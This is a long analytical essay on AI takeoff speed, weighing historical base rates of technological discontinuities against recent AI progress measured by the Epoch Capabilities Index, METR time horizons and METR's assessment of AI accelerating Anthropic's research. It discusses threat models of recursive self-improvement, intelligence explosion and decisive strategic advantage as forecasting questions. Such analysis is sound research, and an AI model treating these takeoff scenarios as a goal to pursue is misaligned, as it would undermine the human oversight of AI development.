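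AI Impacts found more jumps in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to its purpose. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. A possible reason is that people who care about a measure search hard for small improvements and usually find them. Records for the fastest Atlantic crossing weakly support this idea, since progress was much steadier when passenger liners competed for a speed title than in the later era of flight. Companies now work very hard to improve AI's overall usefulness, so it should improve more smoothly than a skill nobody has tried to improve.

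### The two AI trends

Only two of the trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and came when a stronger program appeared and the testers also introduced faster computers. During the same period, machines went from losing to the world champion to beating him, without any large break in the trend.

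AlexNet, a neural network, entered an annual image-labelling contest in 2012. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, and no other team had ever mislabelled less than 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet 3 years ahead of the earlier trend when measured by error rate, 4 years by the logarithm of that rate and 6 years by its reciprocal. The contest had existed for only two years, so that trend is uncertain.

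Ten years of progress in one jump is a demanding standard in a field that moves this quickly. Greenblatt estimated the chance of a sudden jump in AI worth two years of ordinary progress. AlexNet exceeded that on all three scales, but it improved a single narrow ability, and his estimate was about AI in general.

### Sempere's estimate

Sempere tried to avoid the bias towards jumps by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's histories of technology, which other people had compiled for a different purpose. He read briefly about each and judged whether its progress had contained a discontinuity. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big discontinuity.

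Sempere's list is fairer than AI Impacts', but his judgements are looser. He based them mainly on encyclopedia articles, and most have no measured trend behind them. He guessed that a stricter investigation would confirm about a third of the big jumps, or 4 technologies in 50. The two studies overlapped on eight technologies, and AI Impacts had confirmed a jump in three. This is roughly what his guess implies, though eight cases are too few to show much.

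The strict standard can also exclude real jumps. AI Impacts doesn't count the printing press as a robust jump because the surviving records of book prices and output are too patchy, although it did find that the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. Sempere thought a test that excluded printing was removing real discontinuities along with doubtful ones.

He posted his list in the comments on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a discussion that included Yudkowsky and Christiano. One participant thought 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but considered a huge jump around human-level AI much less likely, for several reasons. The jump would have to come at that particular stage, in a field where many people had already spent decades looking for improvements. It would also have to be much larger than most of those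 on the list, and nobody could point to a likely cause. Together, these reasons would have brought his estimate far below 5% if he had ignored the possibility that his whole way of thinking about the question was wrong.

The same participant doubted several of Sempere's examples. Petroleum use grew suddenly after 1850, for instance, but this doesn't mean people's ability to heat and light their homes did too. Another commenter questioned the MOSFET, the type of transistor behind modern chips. The number of computations a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

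How likely a jump is at a particular stage depends on whether one counts years or progress. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or a chance of about 1% in any decade. But a technology might gain 1 unit a year for 85 years and then 15 units in a single year. Only one year in 86 would contain the jump, yet that year would cover 15% of the levels the technology passed through. Human-level AI is a level of ability, so the share of progress that came from large jumps, which was 14%, is more relevant than the yearly rate. That share is probably still too high, given how AI Impacts chose its trends, and using it here assumes that human level is a single point on one scale. Even so, it gives less reason than the yearly rate to be confident that no jump will occur at human level.

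### Were the jumps also broad or secret?

AI Impacts sorted its trends by type but did not rate the ten events for breadth or secrecy, so the ratings here are judgements based on the case histories.

None of the ten was broad in Hanson's sense, and most were very narrow. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Great Eastern could not compete with similar ships on speed. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired a small payload and could hit only a target as large as a city. The nuclear bomb did only one thing, although nuclear physics later had many other uses.

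The Paris Gun, the intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb all came from secretive military programmes. Germany dismantled its Paris Guns and never handed one over to the Allies, although the peace treaty required it to. Parisians could see the damage from the shells, so any secret concerned the gun's design. The atomic bomb comes closest to Hanson's combination, because the jump was enormous and the work was kept secret during the war, but the gain was not broad.

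The other seven were mostly public. A newspaper had offered a large cash prize for the Atlantic flight, and New York held a parade for the telegraph. The superconductors of 1986 and 1987 quickly led to more discoveries in similar materials, so the breakthrough did not stay with one group.

On this reading, no event meets all three requirements. This supports Hanson only mildly, because ten cases are too few to show that such events are very rare. Even if the ten were a random sample, a true rate of one in four would produce no examples about 6% of the time. The method was also badly suited to finding broad advances, because each trend tracks a single quantity. A discovery that moderately improved a hundred activities might not produce a large jump in any of them.

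### How far the past applies to AI

Before completing its investigation, AI Impacts reported finding no convincing reason to think a large discontinuity was more likely in AI than in other technologies, though it considered the question open. It also suggested that a decisive strategic advantage for one party would arguably require a large discontinuity by some measure. Judging by the ten events, a jump looks far from sufficient for such an advantage, since jumps equal to a century's progress in bridges or ship sizes gave nobody power over the rest of the world. A jump may not be necessary either, because fast progress can also widen a modest lead.

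The number of jumps is also a poor guide to how fast progress is. The land speed record rose by about 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles an hour each year soon after they arrived, which is about ninety times faster. This period contains no jump of ten years or more if measured against one straight trend through all the records, but it contains four, the largest of 25 years, if the record is divided into several shorter trends.

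Jumps and faster growth often come together. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She had not checked this carefully. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect continued fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

None of the technologies in the investigation, such as ships and chess programs, did the research that produced its successor. The base rate therefore describes the size of advances that people made, in fields where the number and ability of researchers changed slowly. It is a sensible starting point for Byrnes's algorithm because he expects human researchers to find it, and it should make the jump he predicts look unlikely unless his evidence about the brain is strong.

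Recursive self-improvement is better compared with other feedback loops than with past jumps. AI Impacts accepts that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. But it objects that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate events. It says the argument would be stronger if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. Tadepalli's model provides some of this support, but his central estimate for efficiency is barely above the threshold, and we can't tell from a count of past jumps which side of it AI will be on.

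## Whether AI progress has jumped since 2024

AI Impacts' chess record ends in 2018, and its image-recognition case dates from 2012, so neither covers the language models that now lead the field. Researchers mostly track those models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon. Both show progress speeding up in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to bring more than eight months of progress in two months. Whether either event was a jump depends partly on how the two measures work.

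### Two measures without a natural unit

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, described a way to join about 40 benchmarks into one scale, which became the ECI. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how quickly scores rise once models reach that difficulty. Leaving lucky guesses aside:

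expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

These numbers are estimates based on the scores of about 200 models. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and models 10, 20 and 30 points more capable score 73%, 88% and 95%. Equal steps in capability raise the score by less and less, until only scores on harder benchmarks differ enough to separate the models.

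Epoch defines the size of a point by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. In the original paper's units, the best models improved by only about 0.6 a year.

Stretching one part of a scale more than another can create or remove a jump, but multiplying every score by the same factor can't, because the usual yearly gain is multiplied by that factor too. If a model's usefulness doubled with every 7 points, a straight line on the ECI would mean exponential growth in usefulness. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI is like degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same amount more. Without such a measure, he thinks, nobody can say whether a new model was a big leap or a small one.

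The time horizon is measured in a familiar unit, human working time, because METR timed skilled people on the tasks when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its length depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. According to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and only one hour at 80%.

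Whether progress measured in hours looks like a jump also depends on the scale. Suppose the horizon was 6 hours four months ago, is 12 hours today and reaches 24 hours in another four months. The horizon doubles every four months, so progress is steady on a scale that counts doublings. But someone who counts hours would expect the horizon to grow by another 6 hours, and when it grows by 12, the new model seems to have arrived four months early.

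### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's first analysis found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses METR's revised set of tasks, reports a larger speedup, from about threefold growth per year before 2024 to about tenfold per year since, which means the time horizon doubles roughly twice as often as before.

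Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more thoroughly. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of the record on each of four measures, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth was WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, where a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be why recent training methods have helped less there. It also has only about a year of data from before the change, so a break in its trend would be hard to detect.

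The best predictions came from using two separate trend lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch is cautious about the cause because companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around the same time. The dates also don't match exactly, because the first analysis placed the break in April.

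By September 2026 Epoch AI had updated the slopes of the two lines to 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models also starts higher, at about 4.7 points above the other line in September 2024, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old pace. So reasoning models brought a small jump as well as a lasting increase in speed.

At 6 points a year, a jump would have to be about 60 points to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, scored 126, and the leading models of October 2026 scored about 40 points more. Even if that whole gain had come in one day, it would have been below the threshold.

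### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to only a limited group of users. Until then, its models' scores had followed a straight line on the company's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Anthropic calculated how much steeper the line had become, but the result depended heavily on where it placed the break between the old and new trends.

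| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

At a slope 4.28 times as steep, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview amount to 8.6 months of progress at the earlier rate. Todd reads a later Anthropic chart as showing about six months of progress. He adds that the interval could be called three months, because a full release would have taken longer. With so few models after the break, a delay of a few weeks changes the slope a lot.

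Subtracting the time that actually passed leaves a jump of four to seven months. The ten-year threshold is about 18 to 30 times as large.

METR's time-horizon estimate is too uncertain to show how large the step was. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a wide range of uncertainty, because its benchmark has few tasks that long. That result is compatible with both 16 hours and the roughly 40 hours Todd had predicted from the model's score on Anthropic's index. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, an increase from Opus 4.6's 14 hours to 16 hours would be less than a month of progress, while an increase to 40 hours would be about six and a half months.

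Todd considers several explanations for the step. The result could be noise, since one model is weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic may also have done an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large, and a company can't repeat such an increase every two months. Or models may have been acquiring general skills in planning and correcting errors, which would help with tasks of any length and make the horizon grow faster and faster.

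Todd doubts the explanation that matters most for takeoff, which is that AI had already sped up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's researchers said that Opus 4.6 had made them about twice as productive, and Mythos Preview about four times, but Greenblatt thought the true figure was nearer 1.6. *My picture of the present in AI* explains that making engineering 1.6 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just part of the work, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs. An effect of that size could not have tripled the pace. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it kept the details secret.

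Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey at Anthropic and criticised its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

Epoch's data suggest that Anthropic was partly catching up. The table compares each model's score with Epoch's trend line for reasoning models on the day the model was released. Mythos Preview's score is an outside estimate converted from Anthropic's index, and Todd had heard it was slightly too high.

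| Model | Date | ECI | Points above or below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | about 161 | about +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | −2.1 |
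| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | −2.1 |

Anthropic's two previous models were months behind the field's best, so a model that was on schedule for the whole field would look like a leap compared with them. Mythos Preview was about five weeks ahead of schedule by this estimate, well within the normal variation. This doesn't fully explain away the step. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long independent tasks, while high scores on Epoch's index depend more on mathematics. Programming is more useful for AI research, so a real acceleration could appear on Anthropic's index first.

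### What happened after April

Later public models stayed close to Epoch's trend line. No model in its data beat Fable 5 between June and mid-August 2026, and by then the best score was about two points below the trend. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took first place in the autumn with 166. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 sharing the top spot. The trend, fitted to models up to June, had predicted 167 for that week, with a likely range of 164 to 173.

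These comparisons are slightly rough. Epoch has changed how it calculates the index, and Fable 5.1 had scored 164 in Lee's comparison. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the change in method.

The choice of end date matters more. From September 2024 to October 2025, the record score rose by 12.8 points a year. It then rose by 18.2 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026, 1.4 times as fast. If the second period extends to mid-August, with no new record, its rate falls to 14.4 and the speed-up almost disappears. Each score is also uncertain by about three points in either direction.

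When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of AI progress within two to three months. A sudden doubling across all public models in early 2026 should therefore have been visible by August. A gradual doubling would be harder to detect, and Epoch can't include models that companies haven't released.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

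METR has studied some of that hidden progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

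METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the published evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
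| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at the old pace. It is also very close to the lower of the two ratios for Mythos Preview. The higher ratio, 4.28, described a short burst.

METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the figure for all developers may be less informative.

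Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's claim that people were responsible for the gains in Mythos Preview.

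Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. It also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is better evidence than a company's own announcement because METR saw the data and had no stake in the result, but readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

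Anthropic's public position had been more cautious. It said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

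### How much of the research AI does

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose better software normally supplies 60% of progress and growing computing power the other 40%. To double the total with computing power growing as before, software has to improve about 2.7 times as fast:

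0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2

Cotra then assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, and that doubling its speed through labour alone takes four times as much labour. Making progress 2.7 times as fast would therefore take 2.7², or about seven, times as much. Her range is four to nine. She raises her estimate to about ten for the present, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

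Her answer depends on how far labour can make up for limited computing power. In April, Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff then reported. If that estimate was right, a tenfold or twelvefold gain would be too small to explain the speed METR found.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so they were partly judging their own work.

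The share's rise from 1% to 26% in six months is consistent with steady improvement in ability. If many tasks are about equally difficult, a modest improvement can take a model from leading almost none of them to leading a good part. The curve behind the ECI has the same shape.

The share is also smaller than Cotra's figure suggests. If AI took over 26% of the work and gave no help with the rest, people would finish at most about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Most of a tenfold gain would therefore have to come from help with work that people still lead. Such help clearly provides some gain. Anthropic reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although it said this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

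### A jump, a steeper slope or accelerating growth

AI progress since 2024 looks most like a faster trend, which has probably accelerated further at Anthropic since late 2025. None of the advances resembles the jumps that AI Impacts looked for. The largest were the arrival of reasoning models, worth about nine months of ordinary progress, and Mythos Preview, worth four to seven months on Anthropic's own index. Neither reaches even the two years that Greenblatt used as his standard for a sudden jump.

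This favours Hanson over anyone who expected present methods to produce a sudden leap. It hardly affects Byrnes's view, which is that the leap will come from an algorithm nobody has found yet. Measuring progress in years at the old rate may also mislead if the takeoff is short. Six months is very little compared with ten years, but it would be a quarter of a two-year takeoff.

The steeper slope fits Hanson's view less well. One group of related methods seems to have more than doubled the rate of progress on the ECI, a larger effect than he would expect from a typical innovation. But the benefit arrived over two years, through more than a dozen record-setting models, much as the locomotives in his example improved through many small insights after each big idea. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will fade in 2026 or 2027, because companies could increase their spending on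 reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of the total. The ECI had shown no clear slowdown by October 2026.

Accelerating growth would support the views of Christiano, Davidson and the researchers who warned in September of an intelligence explosion. METR's assessment is the best evidence that growth is accelerating. Epoch's comparison is also compatible with acceleration, since several upward-bending curves predicted the data almost as well as the two straight lines. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

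One year at twice the old speed doesn't show that progress is still accelerating, because a single shift from one steady pace to a faster one would produce the same average. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models in November and found that measurement is also becoming harder just when it is most needed (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. If AI is driving a feedback loop strong enough for an explosion, Anthropic's pace in 2027 should rise well above twice the old rate. If better tools gave the company a one-time gain, its pace should level off, or fall back as new ideas become harder to find.

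## Whether gains arrive across many abilities at once

The ECI gives each model a single score, so a ten-point gain can reflect a small improvement at everything or an enormous improvement at a few things. Hanson's second requirement concerns this difference. He thinks technologies that improve many abilities at once are rare because of a theory about what intelligence consists of.

### Many tools or one way of learning

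Hanson set out the theory in a discussion with staff of the foundation Open Philanthropy, which recorded it in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016). He believes the human brain contains many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task may use many of them. If a task passes through ten modules that each take a tenth of the time, making one module instantaneous reduces the total time by 10%. With a hundred equal modules, the saving is 1%.

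Hanson compared abilities to industries. Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but not over car makers, farms and hospitals. He expects an insight into one part of intelligence to be similarly limited. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he added that most of the value of what people learn at school or work lies in many specific tools, with relatively little in the most general ones. He suspects that people expect intelligence to have a simple core because they picture it as whatever made the mathematician John von Neumann exceptional, and then imagine that he was better at five things rather than 100,000. He recalled that some researchers in the 1960s thought a machine able to play chess would be able to do anything.

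Open Philanthropy saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as important as deep learning had recently been, could bring AI to human level in the ways that matter most. It thought these advances might produce a system that quickly learned to improve in many areas, rather than directly making AI better at everything. The finished system could be as complicated as Hanson believes the brain to be, even though a fairly small set of learning algorithms had produced that complexity.

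These two theories disagree about how much new invention each field requires. Suppose a team makes a program twice as good at translation. If Hanson is right, the team will need mostly new ideas to do the same for chemistry, whereas if Open Philanthropy's alternative is right, the same method will work once someone supplies enough chemistry material to learn from. Counting the parts of the finished program can't settle the question, because both theories allow for a great many.

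The learning theory also implies a delay, because a system that can learn any skill still has to learn each one. It will learn fastest where examples are plentiful and mistakes are easy to detect, so its abilities could become very broad without all improving at once.

### What language models have shown

In 2008 Hanson thought highly of Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written EURISKO. Lenat's team was entering millions of facts by hand in logical form, such as "Bob works as an engineer." Lenat had concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and Hanson found this reasonable. Yudkowsky thought the approach had almost no chance of working.

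Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Language models acquired far more knowledge than Cyc did by learning to predict text, and nobody had to write a separate program for law, cookery or French grammar. The transformer behind them also works for speech and images, so improving it can help in all of these areas. This is the best evidence against Hanson's view of breadth. Yudkowsky later said that Hanson's theory did not allow for a system like GPT-3, and noted that people can design cars without a special brain region for it.

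But AI did not become broad in the way Yudkowsky had expected either. He had thought that about ten deep insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Language models instead needed enormous amounts of computing power and human writing, both of which Hanson had stressed more. They also became broad without redesigning themselves, because human engineers built each new model. In a 2022 exchange with Christiano, a defender of Yudkowsky's views accepted that people might "fumble their way" to very powerful AI before it did much to improve itself.

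One reader who checked the debate's predictions about fifteen years later gave Hanson a slight advantage overall. The replies disagreed about almost every item. One argued that Hanson's theory implied deep learning could not work. Another thought Yudkowsky had made some clear mistakes but that his arguments, unlike Hanson's, could be repaired. The reader also looked in the debate for an unambiguous prediction that simple systems would generalise widely, but found none. Yudkowsky had made the slightly different prediction that an AI as good as people at biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs.

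Hanson could reply that a language model may be broad because its training text is broad. Millions of people wrote down the thousands of specific tools he had in mind, and the model collected them from the text. That could well be true, but what matters for takeoff is that if one method can collect thousands of tools, developers don't have to invent each of them again, and a better method will improve many abilities.

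AI therefore improved broadly without a large jump. Broad gains are less remarkable than Hanson's argument suggests, because AI developers now produce them routinely. Estimates of how likely a future jump in AI is to be broad should start well above the rate for bridges or locomotives, at least if the jump comes from a better way of learning.

### How uneven AI was in late 2026

A system can be much better at some things than at others and still improve at all of them together. If its scores in three subjects go from 20, 50 and 80 to 30, 60 and 90, its abilities are as uneven as before, but it improved equally in all three. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns levels of ability, and only part of it shows how widely the gains spread.

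OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents affect its own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The number of successes per failure rose 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones, so the improvement was fairly similar in both groups.

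Success differed much more by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers delegated easier tasks in one kind of work than in the other, the rates would differ even if agents were equally good at both. Still, a gap this large suggests that AI research draws on several quite different abilities.

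People fill many of the gaps in what agents can do. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI still considered people central to AI development.

Leading in one field does not guarantee a lead in another, either. Lee compared separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. The difference matters for takeoff because software engineering is a larger part of AI research than competition mathematics.

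Benchmarks can also exaggerate how useful a model is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that test designers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. They had models do work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

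Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though they were roughly equal on the ECI, so an index that combines many benchmarks can fail to reflect large differences in practical work. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new version improved by 17 points and OpenAI's did not improve.

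Models also make mistakes that hardly any person would. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They used a question only if at least one of several AI models had failed it, and they wrote four close variants of each. They then dropped every question that fewer than three of four people had solved, or that was ambiguous or otherwise faulty. Removing one variant from each remaining set left 136 families of four questions.

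The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The main score was stricter. It estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, which takes sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. About 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects.

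People and models did badly at different tasks. In the larger set from which the team selected its questions, people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the hardest tasks for models and the easiest for people. Because the team deliberately looked for questions that models fail, the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. But the reversed order of difficulty suggests that abilities that go together in people need not go together in AI.

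These results partly support what Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019, that researchers could not yet reproduce an insect's intelligence because much of it lies in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. AI has since become far more capable, but it is still less reliable at small things than its best performances would suggest.

### Which abilities improve together

*Humanity's First Exam* also tests breadth fairly directly. Developers can let a model reason for longer before it answers, and Kelly and colleagues compared how much this helped with different kinds of question. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Longer reasoning has been one of the most important advances in AI since 2024, and here it helped broadly with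 problems that a model can work through in words but did little for vision.

A new version of a model combines many changes, and its gains spread more widely. The table gives the strict scores for two pairs of successive models.

| Type of task | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 70.8% | 83.3% | 92.5% | 98.3% |
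| Reasoning and language | 81.5% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Space and position | 33.4% | 74.3% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Vision | 30.5% | 62.4% | 73.9% | 90.2% |

Scores improved in seven of the eight comparisons and fell in none. The largest gains came in the weakest areas, and Fable's score for vision doubled. Some of the differences are uncertain, especially in reasoning and language, where there are only 18 families of questions. We also can't tell whether one technique improved several abilities, which would fit Open Philanthropy's theory, or Anthropic and OpenAI fixed each weakness separately, which would fit Hanson's.

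Whether a single advance improves many abilities or only a few may not matter much for the speed of takeoff. A company that can run hundreds of improvement projects in parallel can improve all of a model's abilities within a few months, even if each project is narrow. Breadth matters more for a small team that has only one discovery to rely on.

### Starting with AI research alone

In Hanson's 2017 description of foom, the AI has to outperform the rest of the world at only one key task, either theft or innovation. An AI that wins by innovation eventually becomes broadly capable, but the advance that starts the process could be narrow.

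An advance in one ability can lead indirectly to advances in many others. For example, an AI might be outstanding at AI research but poor at most other things, including chemistry and military planning. It could still design a learning method that needs a tenth as many examples, or build a simulated laboratory in which its successor can practise. Its owners could then use the new method to train the successor in chemistry, engineering and strategy.

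The length of this second step depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. As an invented example, suppose that mastering a new field would take two years at today's pace, including six months of physical tests that can't be sped up. If AI makes the rest ten times as fast, the field takes about eight months. If AI could speed up all of the work that much, it would take less than two and a half months. Several fields could advance at the same time, but purely digital skills would probably follow much sooner than skills such as running a factory.

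The first step has already begun, at least at Anthropic. Cotra notes that the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration from AI. The threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. From her reading of METR's assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. However, unlike the narrow research specialist in the example, the models responsible are general ones that the company also sells for many other kinds of work.

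Christiano's argument in the 2022 exchange implies this. He wrote that improving AI is one of many things people do, and that there is no particular reason for AI to surpass them at it long before it surpasses them at other things. He roughly guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it became superhuman at AI research. He also expected uneven progress within AI research, with people continuing to add value in some parts after AI had taken over others. He thought that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in the rest of the economy.

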